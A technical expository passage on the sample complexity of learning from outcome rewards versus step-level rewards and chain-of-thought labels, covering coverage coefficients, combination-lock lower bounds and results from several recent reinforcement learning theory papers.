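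Linear programming, a standard method for solving large systems of linear inequalities, finds weights that satisfy them all in polynomial time. With answers alone, the learner is given only the last token. The tokens before it are missing and depend on the same unknown weights, so the learner can no longer write a simple inequality.

The steps reduce the number of examples only modestly. Although the weights can be any real numbers, they produce only about $2^{d^2}$ different functions on $d$ bits, up to a constant in the exponent. On the order of $d^2/\varepsilon$ final answers are therefore enough, even for chains of a million tokens. Hanneke and colleagues proved that $d/\varepsilon$ worked solutions are enough, so the steps save a factor of at most about $d$. In a simulation by Altabaa and colleagues with $d = 8$ and 16 steps, the predicted saving from step labels, based on the CoT information,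 was about sixfold, and the measured saving was about fivefold.

Even this saving depends on the examples being random. Doron-Arad and colleagues proved that if an adversary chooses the inputs, the best learner makes on the order of $d^2$ mistakes with either kind of label.

Joshi and colleagues proved that, under a standard assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn iterated linear thresholds from answers alone. Such an algorithm could not reliably get even 51% of new answers right, whatever form its predictor took. The assumption is that small circuits of threshold gates with a fixed number of layers are hard to learn, which is true if, for example, no efficient algorithm can break RSA encryption. Joshi and colleagues showed that a single threshold function, applied repeatedly to a suitably rewritten input, can imitate any such circuit, so an efficient method for learning the function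 from its final outputs could also be used to learn the circuit.

For $d = 100$, the steps therefore reduce the number of examples by a factor of at most about 100, but they also make the calculation routine. Without them, no known efficient algorithm can do it, although Gaussian elimination can learn parity efficiently if the labels are correct.

Joshi and colleagues extended the same approach to computer programs in general. They represent a program as a Turing machine, a simple model computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a table of rules. A machine with 50 states has at most $300^{150}$ possible tables. The logarithm of that number is about 856, whether the machine runs for a hundred steps or a billion, so a few hundred thousand answers are enough to determine its behaviour to within an error of 1%. Finding a table that fits those answers is hard, since short programs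 can compute pseudorandom functions. If the training data also show each step the machine takes, the learner can read the rules off the data in time polynomial in the length of the run.

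## Recovering step rewards from total scores

With outcome rewards, a learner sees every step of each attempt, which answer-only labels leave out. It gets only a total score for the attempt, so it has to work out how that total divides among the steps. With 20 steps and two possible actions at each, there are over a million possible trajectories, but if the step rewards add up to the total, the learner can manage with totals for just 21 of them.

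### Three totals give the fourth

Suppose a learner makes two choices, each left or right, and then receives a total score. The second choice is the same whatever the learner chose first, so there is only one state per step. The records contain three of the four possible trajectories:

| First choice | Second choice | Total |
|---|---|---|
| left | left | 5 |
| left | right | 8 |
| right | left | 3 |
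| right | right | ? |

When the first choice is left, switching the second choice from left to right adds 3 to the total. The total is the sum of two rewards, and the second reward depends only on the second choice, so the same switch must also add 3 when the first choice is right, which makes the missing total 6.

With $H$ steps there are $2^H$ totals, but $H + 1$ numbers describe them all. One is the total for going left at every step, and the others are the changes in that total from going right instead at each step. The best policy goes right wherever the change is positive, even if that whole trajectory was never recorded.

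The totals do not determine the step rewards. The first choice might earn 3 for left and 1 for right, and the second 2 for left and 5 for right. The four totals would be the same if the first choice earned 0 for left and −2 for right, and the second 5 for left and 8 for right. The difference doesn't affect which policy to choose, because both versions rank every policy the same way.

### From totals to a policy

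Jia and colleagues prove that a similar approach works in much more general problems. The learner has a fixed dataset of $n$ trajectories, all recorded by one policy $\mu$, each with its exact total $R$. It also has $N$ candidate reward functions, one of which is correct. It splits the dataset in half and uses the first half to find the candidate whose sums best match the totals:

$$\hat r = \arg\min_r \sum_{(\tau, R)} \Big(\sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h, a_h) - R\Big)^2.$$

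In the second half, the learner replaces each total with the estimated reward $\hat r(s_h, a_h)$ at every step. The result has the same format as data with step rewards, so any algorithm designed for step rewards can use it.

The difficulty is that the new policy will produce different trajectories from $\mu$. A good fit means that $\hat r$ adds up correctly on trajectories that $\mu$ tends to produce, and it might be badly wrong on others. How much this matters depends on how well the data cover the new policy $\pi$. Let $d^\pi(s_h, a_h)$ be the probability that $\pi$ reaches state $s_h$ and takes action $a_h$ there, and let $d^\pi(\tau)$ be the probability that it produces the whole trajectory $\tau$. State-action coverage and trajectory coverage are then

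$$C_{\text{sa}}(\pi) = \max_{h,\,s_h,\,a_h} \frac{d^\pi(s_h, a_h)}{d^\mu(s_h, a_h)}, \qquad C_{\text{traj}}(\pi) = \max_\tau \frac{d^\pi(\tau)}{d^\mu(\tau)}.$$

Smaller values mean better coverage. In the left-or-right problem with 20 steps, suppose $\mu$ chooses at random. The best policy always takes the better action, and $\mu$ takes it half the time, so $C_{\text{sa}} = 2$. But $\mu$ produces the best trajectory with probability only $1/2^{20}$, so $C_{\text{traj}} = 2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$.

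A simple analysis of the fitted rewards would involve $C_{\text{traj}}$. Jia and colleagues prove a bound that involves only $C_{\text{sa}}$. They scale rewards so that every total lies between 0 and 1. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, every policy $\pi$ then satisfies

$$|\hat J(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim H^{3/2} \sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{sa}}(\pi)\,\log(N/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $\hat J(\pi)$ is the average total that $\pi$ would earn if $\hat r$ were correct, and $\lesssim$ leaves out a constant factor. The final policy falls short of the best one by at most a term of this size, plus whatever error the chosen algorithm would make with the rewards it was given.

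Better coverage would also help a learner with real step rewards, because in the worst case it needs at least order $C_{\text{sa}}/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy. The two kinds of reward are equivalent in the sense that using totals instead of step rewards increases the number of trajectories needed by some factors of $H$, but does not replace $C_{\text{sa}}$ with the much larger $C_{\text{traj}}$.

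In this version of the theorem, the data must cover every policy the algorithm might return, including bad ones. Otherwise $\hat r$ might greatly overrate an action that $\mu$ rarely took, and the algorithm might build its policy around that action. Jia and colleagues also give a pessimistic version, which evaluates each policy using an unfavourable reward function that still fits the totals reasonably well. The data then need to cover only the best policy.

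### Why cancelling errors do little harm

Let $f(s, a)$ be the error in the estimated reward for one step, and $f(\tau)$ the sum of these errors along a trajectory. Fitting the total scores makes only $f(\tau)$ small, so the errors at individual steps could still be large if they cancel.

For example, suppose that in the two-step problem $\hat r$ is 1 too high for left at the first step and for right at the second, and 1 too low for the other two actions. The errors cancel in the totals for left-left and right-right, but the total for left-right is 2 too high and the total for right-left is 2 too low. A dataset with only left-left and right-right would not reveal any error. But if $\mu$'s second action is independent of its first, the data will also include left-right and right-left, which reveal the errors.

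The same thing happens wherever trajectories meet. Suppose $\mu$ can reach a state $s$ by several paths and leave it by several paths. Because $\mu$ chooses based only on the current state, every path into $s$ can continue along every path out of it, and the errors have to cancel in all of these combinations. This is possible only if the error accumulated on the way to $s$ has about the same value, $g(s)$, for every path into $s$. A step from $s$ to $s'$ must then have an error of about $g(s') - g(s)$.

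These differences cancel along any trajectory, because each $g(s)$ is added on arrival and subtracted on departure. They cancel even along trajectories that $\mu$ never produced, as long as the individual steps appear in the data. So the new policy can combine recorded steps in a new order without making the total error large.

There can be exceptional states where this pattern breaks down. But $\mu$ must visit them rarely, or the fitted totals would be visibly wrong, and $\pi$ visits them at most $C_{\text{sa}}(\pi)$ times as often as $\mu$ does. By adding up the possible failures over all $H$ steps, Jia and colleagues obtain their change-of-measure lemma:

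$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[f(\tau)^2] \le 7425\, H^3\, C_{\text{sa}}(\pi)\, \mathbb{E}_\mu[f(\tau)^2].$$

By the same argument, the recovered rewards may be a poor guide to where a mistake happened. Fitting can shift credit between neighbouring steps without making the totals wrong, so a blunder at step 3 might appear as low rewards for every action available at step 4. A developer who wants to locate mistakes needs other information, such as how much each action changes the average result of continuations sampled from that point.

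Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization*, found a much shorter proof with a better bound. Let $\bar f(s)$ be the average error still to come when $\mu$ continues from $s$, and define

$$\delta_h = f(s_h, a_h) + \bar f(s_{h+1}) - \bar f(s_h).$$

This is how much step $h$ changes the forecast of the total error. The total error equals the initial forecast, $\delta_0 = \bar f(s_1)$, plus all the changes. Under $\mu$, each change averages zero whatever happened earlier, because $\bar f$ already accounts for everything that was predictable. The changes are therefore uncorrelated with one another and with the initial forecast, so the mean squares add up:

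$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[f(\tau)^2] = \sum_{h=0}^{H} \mathbb{E}_\mu[\delta_h^2].$$

Squares are never negative, so nothing on the right can cancel. If the total error is small on the recorded data, every $\delta_h$ must be small there too. Under $\pi$ the changes no longer have to average zero, but the square of each average is at most $C_{\text{sa}}(\pi)$ times its mean square under $\mu$. Combining the $H$ steps with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

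$$\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[f(\tau)]\big)^2 \le H\, C_{\text{sa}}(\pi)\, \mathbb{E}_\mu[f(\tau)^2].$$

This bounds the average error rather than the average squared error, which is enough because $J(\pi)$ is an average. For 100 steps, replacing $H^3$ with $H$ reduces the number of trajectories needed for the guarantee by a factor of 10,000, and the better constant reduces it further.

### How many more trajectories totals require

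Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, work out more precisely what is lost by using totals instead of step rewards. Their algorithm fits the step rewards together with estimates of future reward. It is pessimistic, so the data only have to cover the best policy. The totals can be noisy, as long as the noise averages to zero.

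They also use a different scale. Each step reward lies between 0 and 1, so totals range from 0 to $H$, whereas Jia and colleagues scale totals to lie between 0 and 1. An error of $\varepsilon$ on the larger scale is an error of $\varepsilon/H$ on the smaller one. Since the number of trajectories grows like $1/\varepsilon^2$, converting a result to the larger scale multiplies it by $H^2$:

| Result | Totals from 0 to 1 | Totals from 0 to $H$ |
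|---|---|---|
| Fitting rewards, Jia and colleagues' lemma | $H^3 C_{\text{sa}} \log N/\varepsilon^2$ | $H^5 C_{\text{sa}} \log N/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Fitting rewards, Yuan and colleagues' lemma | $H C_{\text{sa}} \log N/\varepsilon^2$ | $H^3 C_{\text{sa}} \log N/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Learning a policy from totals, Ren and Xie's algorithm | $H^2 C_{\text{sa}}/\varepsilon^2$ | $H^4 C_{\text{sa}}/\varepsilon^2$ |
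| Learning a policy from totals, lower bound | $H^2/\varepsilon^2$ | $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Learning a policy from step rewards, lower bound | $H/\varepsilon^2$ | $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ |

The last three rows leave out logarithms. When $C_{\text{sa}}$ is constant, order $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories are therefore necessary and sufficient with totals on the larger scale. The lower bound for step rewards, which Ren and Xie take from earlier work, is smaller by a factor of $H$. For 100 steps and an error of 1% of the largest possible total, the two bounds are 100 million trajectories for totals and 1 million for step rewards, ignoring constants.

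However, a trajectory with step rewards contains $H$ scores, while a trajectory with a total contains only one, so at these rates both learners use order $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ scores. If a grader charged per score and attempts were free to generate, learning from totals would cost no more than learning from step rewards.

The lower bound for totals comes from the left-or-right problem with noise. At each step, one action has an average reward of $(1 + \Delta)/2$ and the other $(1 - \Delta)/2$. The learner receives a single label per trajectory, either 0 or $H$, and each better action makes $H$ slightly more likely.

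Switching one action changes the average label by $\Delta$, while noise alone typically varies the label by about $H/2$. Detecting the change therefore takes on the order of $H^2/\Delta^2$ trajectories. A learner that cannot detect it picks the wrong action about half the time and loses around $H\Delta/2$ in total. If this loss is $\varepsilon$, then $\Delta$ is about $2\varepsilon/H$, and the learner needs on the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories.

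Ren and Xie attribute the extra factor of $H$ to compressing many step rewards into one label. In this example, though, much of the cost comes from noise. The same calculation with other kinds of feedback gives:

| What the learner sees for each trajectory | Typical noise | Trajectories needed |
|---|---|---|
| The exact total | none | about $H + 1$ |
| A noisy reward of 0 or 1 at every step | about 1/2 per step | $H^2/\varepsilon^2$ |
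| The sum of those noisy rewards | about $\sqrt{H}/2$ | $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ |
| One label, either 0 or $H$ | about $H/2$ | $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ |

Adding up the noisy step rewards adds one factor of $H$, and replacing their sum with an all-or-nothing label adds another. With exact totals, as in Jia and colleagues' theorem, the problem is a system of linear equations. So the $H^4$ rate reflects the difficulty of learning from noisy outcomes more than from totals in general.

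The missing logarithms also matter here, because the left-or-right problem has $2^H$ candidate reward functions, so $\log N$ is about $0.69H$, another factor of $H$. If we include it, Ren and Xie's guarantee for their algorithm no longer matches the lower bound on this problem. Fitting the rewards and taking the better action at each step does match the lower bound, because the second row of the results table then becomes order $H^4/\varepsilon^2$.

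Both papers extend their results to data that only record which of two trajectories a person preferred. They use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring a trajectory with total $R$ to one with total $R'$ is $e^{\gamma R}/(e^{\gamma R} + e^{\gamma R'})$, where $\gamma$ sets how decisive the preferences are. The learner picks the reward function that makes the recorded preferences most likely. The bounds depend on $C_{\text{sa}}$ as before, but they also grow exponentially with the range of possible totals. If one trajectory is far better than another, it wins almost every comparison, so the comparisons no longer show how much better it is. With $\gamma = 1$ and totals from 0 to 20, the exponential factor multiplies the number of comparisons in Ren and Xie's bound by about a billion. Jia and colleagues also cover direct preference optimization, a popular method that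 trains a policy on preferences without a separate reward model. For this method, they have to assume a limit on how much any candidate policy's probability for a whole trajectory can differ from the data policy's.

### When the state is the whole text

All of this depends on trajectories sharing states, and they usually don't when a language model writes one token at a time. Yuan and colleagues define the state in the standard way, as the prompt plus every token written so far. Two solutions to the same question that differ in one early word are therefore in different states from that word on, even if the rest of the text is identical.

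In the two-step problem, the second choice would then happen in one state after left and in another after right, so there would be four second-step rewards instead of two. Switching the second choice from left to right would still add 3 after a first choice of left, but it could change the total by any amount after a first choice of right, so the fourth total could be any number. With $H$ steps, each of the $2^H$ totals can vary independently, unless the class of candidate reward functions rules this out.

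Jia and colleagues acknowledge this problem. The last state and action together contain the entire text, so the probability of visiting them is the probability of writing that text. State-action coverage is therefore as demanding as trajectory coverage. The same is true of the parity puzzle, whose state contains all the steps written so far.

The coverage number can be enormous. Suppose a policy always writes one particular solution of 500 tokens, and the data-collecting policy would choose each of those tokens with probability 0.9. The data-collecting policy then writes the whole solution about once in $10^{23}$ attempts. The equivalence between step rewards and totals still formally holds, since both bounds contain the same coverage number. But when both bounds are too large to be useful, we can learn very little from them about which kind of feedback is better.

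Trajectory coverage isn't always this bad. Suppose the data-collecting policy solves each question in one attempt out of ten, and a second policy writes the same correct solutions in the same proportions but never writes an incorrect one. The second policy is exactly ten times as likely to write each correct solution, so $C_{\text{traj}}$ is 10, however long the solutions are. Foster and colleagues use a similar coverage number, which is roughly how many responses one has to sample to get a good one. Outcome rewards can therefore work well for a model that already succeeds fairly often. This conclusion doesn't require the change-of-measure lemma, because a bound in terms of $C_{\text{traj}}$ follows directly from the definition.

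Yuan and colleagues use their lemma to analyse a method for training language models on outcome rewards, and they stress that the bound depends on state-action coverage rather than trajectory coverage. But the two kinds of coverage are the same when a model answers a single prompt and the state is defined as the whole text so far.

The lemma is more useful when a shorter description of the situation is enough. Jia and colleagues give the example of a robot that can reach the same position by different routes. Some reasoning tasks could have this property too. Abbe and colleagues' inductive scratchpad lets a model see only the question and its latest step. For a running parity, all histories that lead to the same result at the same point would then merge into one state. Keeping only the latest step would not suit a proof in which a late step might rely on any earlier line.

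### Data from a policy with memory

The lemma also requires that $\mu$ choose its actions from the current state alone. Suppose the two-step problem has one state per step, but $\mu$ makes its first choice at random and then repeats it. The data contain only left-left and right-right, in equal shares. At each step, each action appears half the time, so $C_{\text{sa}}$ is at most 2 for every policy. But the data don't include the total for left-right, so the cancelling errors from the earlier example would go undetected. With step rewards, the learner would see a separate reward for each of the four actions and could detect the errors.

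Pooling data from different policies can have the same effect. If one policy always goes left and another always goes right, each chooses from the current state alone, but their pooled data are the same as those from the policy that repeats its first choice. This could easily happen, because large datasets often combine attempts from several sources. State-action coverage can then look excellent even though the totals are not enough to recover the rewards.

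Memory also makes it harder to describe a language model's situation more briefly. If the model still reads the whole text, its next step can depend on details that the shorter description leaves out. Two histories with the same description may then continue differently, and errors can again cancel in the data but not for a new policy. The inductive scratchpad avoids this because the model cannot see the earlier steps.

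### Additive rewards, candidate functions and computation

The method in the worked example also fails if the outcome is not a sum. Suppose the score is 1 if both choices are right and 0 otherwise. The learner cannot work out from three scores of 0 how much each choice contributes, and Ren and Xie prove that for longer problems of this kind the number of trajectories needed can grow exponentially.

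Any score can be written as a sum of step rewards if the state includes the whole history, with the last step receiving the entire score and every other step receiving zero. But then trajectories that diverge never reach the same state again, so state-action coverage becomes trajectory coverage again. The theorem is therefore most useful when the state contains enough information for the rewards to add up to the score but leaves out most of the history.

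Another assumption is that one of the candidate reward functions is correct. If none is, the learner can only find the closest one, and more data will not remove the remaining error. By the lemma, if the closest candidate's totals are typically wrong by $\eta$ on the recorded trajectories, the estimated value of a new policy can be wrong by at most roughly $\eta\sqrt{H C_{\text{sa}}}$. With 100 steps and $C_{\text{sa}} = 10$, a typical error of 0.01 on the data could become an error of about 0.3, on a scale where the largest possible total is 1. In this worst case, a reward function can match the recorded totals well and still rank new policies badly.

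Adding candidates makes it more likely that one of them is correct, but it also increases $\log N$. For a large neural network with few restrictions, $\log N$ may be so large that the bound is of little use. The theorem also applies only to a fixed set of recorded attempts, so it does not cover a learner that has to explore and collect its own data.

Finally, the theorem puts no limit on the computation needed to find the best candidate. In a parity task with 256 switches, of which 128 count, suppose each attempt's reward is a mark for whether its final answer is right. There is one candidate reward function for each possible subset of 128 switches. If 10% of the marks are wrong at random, a little over 800 marked attempts on random inputs are enough to identify the correct subset with probability above 99.9%. But finding it means solving the noisy parity problem, which has no known practical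 algorithm at this size.

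## Cases where outcome rewards need exponentially more data

Jia and colleagues' offline theorem applies when an attempt's score is the sum of its step rewards. Ren and Xie prove that its conclusion fails badly under another natural scoring rule, the all-success outcome, in which an attempt scores 1 if every step is right and 0 otherwise.

### One success in a million attempts

The example is the left-or-right problem again, now set up like a combination lock. Each of the $H$ steps has one state and two actions, and the correct actions together form a hidden code. The recorded attempts come from a policy that chooses at random, so each one matches the code with probability $1/2^H$. With 20 steps, that is one attempt in 1,048,576, so a dataset of 10,000 attempts has a 99% chance of containing only zero rewards.

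Each outcome reward of zero rules out only one code. With step rewards, one attempt would reveal the whole code, because a 1 confirms the recorded action and a 0 means the other action was right. If the outcome reward were the number of right steps, about 20 attempts would usually be enough.

State-action coverage gives no sign of the difficulty. As in the original left-or-right problem, $C_{\text{sa}}$ is only 2, although trajectory coverage is $2^{20}$.

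To prove that no learner can do well, Ren and Xie compare two possible codes. A random attempt can help tell them apart only if it matches one of them exactly, which happens with probability $2 \cdot 2^{-H} = 2^{1-H}$. Among $n$ attempts, the probability of at least one match is at most $n \cdot 2^{1-H}$. Without a match, the data are the same under both codes, so the learner can only guess between them. It therefore guesses wrong with probability at least $\tfrac12(1 - n \cdot 2^{1-H})$ for at least one of the codes.

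A wrong guess is expensive. If a policy's most likely action is wrong at even one step, it takes the right action there at most half the time, so it opens the lock at most half the time. The best policy always opens it. Multiplying the two halves gives

$$\text{expected loss} \ge \tfrac14\left(1 - n \cdot 2^{1-H}\right).$$

With 20 steps, this lower bound falls to 1/8 only when $n$ reaches $2^{18}$, or about 262,000 trajectories.

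The true requirement is higher, because the proof treats the learner as if it had already narrowed the search to two codes. A learner that starts with all 1,048,576 has a 22% chance of finding the right one in 262,000 random attempts, and if it fails, it has learned almost nothing about which code is right. Reducing the expected loss to 1/8 takes about 2.2 million attempts.

Choosing the attempts instead of taking them from a fixed dataset helps only a little. A learner that tries a different code each time still needs about 524,000 attempts on average. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) generalizes this argument to methods that sample responses from a starting model and can query only an outcome reward. To reproduce the distribution of good responses, such a method must score a number of responses proportional to the coverage number. In the proof, a method that scores fewer than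 one fortieth of that number has at most a 25% chance of seeing any success.

This is compatible with Foster and colleagues' finding that a learner can need few reward queries even when the coverage number is huge, because they studied a class simple enough that the score of one response is informative about others. In the lock, a failed code gives no information about the remaining ones.

### How much step information survives in the score

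Ren and Xie measure the damage done by a scoring rule with a coefficient $\kappa$. Take two candidate reward functions $r$ and $r'$, and let $R(\tau; r)$ be the score that $r$ implies for trajectory $\tau$. Then

$$\kappa = \sup_{r \ne r'} \frac{\sum_{h=1}^H \mathbb{E}_\mu\big[(r_h - r'_h)^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[(R(\tau; r) - R(\tau; r'))^2\big]}.$$

The numerator is how much the two candidates differ on individual steps, and the denominator is how much their scores differ. A large $\kappa$ means two candidates can differ greatly on the steps and still give nearly identical scores.

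If two codes for the lock differ at every step, their step rewards always differ, so the numerator is $H$. Their scores differ only when an attempt matches one of the codes, so the denominator is $2^{1-H}$. This makes $\kappa$ at least $H \cdot 2^{H-1}$, or about 10.5 million for 20 steps. If the score were the number of correct steps, the same two codes would give a denominator of $H$ and a ratio of 1.

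Ren and Xie prove that a number of trajectories proportional to $\kappa$ is enough to recover the step rewards to a given accuracy, and that with noisy scores some pairs of candidates require that many. However, $\kappa$ can overstate the data needed for sums. It would be infinite whenever credit can shift between neighbouring steps without changing any total, although such shifts are harmless. They therefore treat sums with a separate argument, which gives the same bound as $\kappa = 1$.

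A second coefficient, $\chi$, concerns planning. A learner that plans backwards from the last step estimates the value of each action from its immediate reward and the expected later reward. When the score is a sum, a difference in the reward at one step changes this value by the same amount, and $\chi = 1$. Under the all-success rule, the difference is multiplied by the probability that all the remaining steps succeed. If that probability is always at least $v$, then $\chi$ is at most $1/v^2$. For example, if 19 steps remain and each succeeds at least 99% of the time, $v$ is about 0.83 and $\chi$ is at most about 1.5. If each step succeeds only half the time, $v$ is $1/2^{19}$ and the upper bound on $\chi$ is about 275 billion.

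A version of Ren and Xie's algorithm needs only polynomially many trajectories if both coefficients are moderate, the learner knows the scoring rule, and the rule meets some technical conditions. Several other rules can also give very different attempts the same score. One of Ren and Xie's examples is a "game-over" rule, which adds up rewards through the first one that is zero or negative and ignores everything after it. An attempt that earns 1, 1 and −1 gets the same score of 1 as an attempt that earns 0.1 on each of ten steps, so the score doesn't distinguish a failure at step 3 from slow, steady progress.

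### Exploring with outcome rewards

A learner that collects its own data must find the useful states itself instead of relying on someone else to have recorded the right attempts. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) prove in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* that it can do this efficiently from outcome rewards if the score is again a sum and the environment has low coverability.

Coverability is the best state-action coverage that any single dataset could offer for all the candidate policies at once:

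$$C_{\text{cov}} = \min_{\mu} \; \max_{\pi,\, h,\, s_h,\, a_h} \frac{d^\pi(s_h, a_h)}{\mu(s_h, a_h)}.$$

Here $\mu$ can be any distribution over states and actions at each step, even one that no policy would produce. The learner doesn't need to know $\mu$ or have data from it, so coverability is a property of the environment and the candidate policies. For example, a robot with 50 positions and four moves in each has a coverability of at most 200, however many routes it could take, because a uniform $\mu$ gives every pair of position and move a probability of 1/200.

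When totals lie between 0 and 1, the learner needs on the order of

$$\frac{C_{\text{cov}}\, H^3 \log N}{\varepsilon^2}$$

attempts to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy, leaving out other logarithms. As before, $\log N$ measures the size of the candidate classes, which now include value functions (estimates of future reward) as well as reward functions. The comparable bound for step rewards is smaller by only about a factor of $H$, so Chen and colleagues call the two kinds of feedback "almost" statistically equivalent in this setting.

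In each round, the optimistic algorithm looks for a reward function and a value function that fit the recorded totals, are consistent with each other and predict as much reward as possible. It then follows the resulting policy for the first $h$ steps and a fixed reference policy for the rest, once for each $h$ from 1 to $H$. Because the reference policy never changes, comparing attempts that switch to it at neighbouring steps helps isolate what a single step contributed.

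It would be simpler to fit the reward function first and then plan with it, as the offline method does. When the learner collects its own data, this can fail forever. Chen and colleagues give an example with two steps, where the action at the first step makes no difference and the learner has two candidate reward functions:

| Candidate | Step 1 | Step 2, left | Step 2, right | Total, left | Total, right |
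|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Wrong rewards | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

If the learner has only ever gone right, both candidates fit its data perfectly. If it then chooses the wrong one, going right looks best, so it keeps going right, collects more data that both candidates fit, and never learns that going left gives a reward of 0.40.

Fitting rewards and values together avoids this problem. Both candidates still fit the data, but the true one predicts a total of 0.40 and the wrong one 0.39, so an optimistic learner picks the true one and goes left. It then observes a total of 0.40, which rules out the wrong candidate. Occasional random actions would also solve this small example, but they explore long problems poorly, as the lock example shows.

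The bound does not count computation, and finding the best pair of functions may take a lot of it. A simpler algorithm exists for environments where each action has a predictable result, as when a language model adds a token to its text. But if the state is the whole text, coverability can be very large. Suppose the candidate policies include, for each of $M$ texts, one that always writes that text. Then $\mu$ must give each text a probability of at least $1/C_{\text{cov}}$. These probabilities cannot total more than 1, so $C_{\text{cov}}$ is at least $M$.

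### A clue that cancels in the total

Outcome rewards can require exponentially more attempts than step rewards if coverability is high, even when the score is a sum. Chen and colleagues show this with a two-step problem that is easy with step rewards.

The learner first chooses a direction $a$ from a long list of directions in $d$-dimensional space. One of them, $v$, is the target. The inner product $\langle a, v \rangle$ measures how closely the two directions agree. It is 1 if the learner has chosen the target and at most $b$ otherwise, where $b$ is less than 1. The second step offers no real choice and simply pays a reward that depends on $a$:

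$$r_1 = \tfrac13\big(1 + \langle a, v\rangle + \mathrm{ReLU}(\langle a, v\rangle - b)\big), \qquad r_2 = \tfrac13\big(1 - \langle a, v\rangle\big).$$

Both are generalized linear rewards, meaning that each is a fixed function of one weighted sum, $\langle a, v \rangle$.

With step rewards, the learner can ignore the complicated first reward and learn from the second. Each value of $r_2$ gives one linear equation in the $d$ unknown coordinates of $v$, so $d$ independent directions are enough without noise. With noise, standard methods need about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ attempts.

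With outcome rewards, the learner sees only

$$r_1 + r_2 = \tfrac13\big(2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(\langle a, v\rangle - b)\big).$$

The linear parts cancel and the ReLU is zero unless $a$ is the target, so every wrong direction has the same average score of 2/3, however close it is to the target. With $b = 2/3$, the target averages 7/9. The learner can do no better than try the directions one by one, and there are exponentially many of them. In 100 dimensions, the construction allows about 640 million directions. With exact step rewards, 100 of them would be enough to solve the problem.

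The remaining problem is a ReLU bandit. In a bandit problem, the learner repeatedly chooses an action and immediately receives a reward, with no later steps to plan for. In a ReLU bandit, the reward is flat except in a small region around the target, so attempts outside that region don't reveal where the target is. Earlier work showed that such problems can take exponentially many attempts. Chen and colleagues add a hint about the distance to the target to the reward at one step and subtract it from the reward at the next, so only a learner with step rewards can use it.

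Shifting credit between neighbouring steps was harmless in the offline theorem, but here the shifted credit contains the clue that makes the search easy.

This is consistent with the positive result because the upper bound for outcome rewards is also exponential here. Each direction leads to its own state, so coverability equals the number of directions. With step rewards, the learner avoids this exponential requirement because it can use the simple formula for $r_2$ to draw conclusions about directions it has never tried.

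### Two further separations

Two papers from 2026 find other reasons why outcome rewards can need exponentially more data. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, divide each attempt into $m$ equal segments and give the learner feedback on each one. They measure regret, the total reward lost over all attempts compared with always following the best policy. If the feedback is the segment's total reward plus noise, the number of segments hardly affects regret, so one total for the whole attempt is nearly as good as a reward for every step.

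The result is very different if the feedback is a yes-or-no verdict whose probability of "yes" is $1/(1 + e^{-R})$, where $R$ is the segment's total. Regret must then include a factor of

$$\exp\left(\frac{H\, r_{\max}}{2m}\right),$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward for one step. With 100 steps and $r_{\max} = 1$, this factor is about $5 \times 10^{21}$ for a single verdict at the end, 148 for ten segments and 1.6 for a verdict on every step. The cause is that the verdicts saturate. Totals of 49 and 50 both produce "yes" practically every time, so the learner cannot tell which attempt was better. The bounds for preference data contain an exponential factor for the same reason. If the whole attempt's total could not exceed 1, the factor would be at most 1.6 even with a single verdict, so long attempts are not a problem in themselves.

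In *Learning Markov Decision Processes under Fully Bandit Feedback*, Zhuo, Gupta and Nagarajan (2026) study a learner that receives the total reward but, unlike in the usual outcome-reward setting, does not see which states it passed through. With $A$ actions per state, its regret over $T$ attempts must be at least of order $A^{H/2}\sqrt{T}$ in the worst case, even with only two states at each step. When the learner can see its trajectory, earlier work gives bounds that are polynomial in $H$. A language model can see its own text, so this lower bound doesn't apply to it directly. But the result shows how much the positive results for outcome rewards rely on the learner seeing its steps, even if nobody grades them.

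### Shared authors, different assumptions

The equivalence theorems and the separations are not the work of rival camps. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie proved the offline equivalence, and the same three, with Fan Chen, proved both the positive result for exploration and the ReLU separation. Xie is also a co-author of the all-success bound. The results differ because they assume different things:

| Result | Score | Data | Quantity that stays small | Attempts with outcome rewards |
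|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | sum of step rewards | fixed dataset | state-action coverage | polynomial |
| Chen and colleagues, algorithm | sum of step rewards | learner explores | coverability | polynomial |
| Chen and colleagues, separation | sum of step rewards | learner explores | dimension $d$ of the rewards | exponential in $d$ |
| Ren and Xie, all-success | 1 only if every step is right | fixed dataset | state-action coverage | exponential in $H$ |

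Good coverage is not enough to justify outcome rewards if the outcome reward is not the sum of the step rewards. A simple formula for the step rewards is also not enough if the learner never sees them separately.

### Mathematics problems with a checked answer

A mathematics problem marked only on its final answer looks most like the lock. One wrong line usually makes the answer wrong, and a mark of 0 doesn't show which line it was. The ReLU example fits less well because it needs step rewards that contain a useful hint and then cancel exactly. Marks for whether each line is valid don't normally cancel like this.

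But a trained language model doesn't choose its steps by tossing a coin. If each step is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, the average number of attempts per success is $1/p^H$:

| Probability that a step is right | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,048,576 | about $10^{30}$ |
| 0.8 | 87 | 4.9 billion |
| 0.95 | 2.8 | 169 |
| 0.99 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

The growth is exponential in every row, but it has little effect at these lengths for a model that gets 99% of its steps right. Outcome rewards can therefore be practical for one model but impractical for a slightly weaker one on the same problems. These bounds also leave out the training algorithm, which affects how training behaves when successes are rare.

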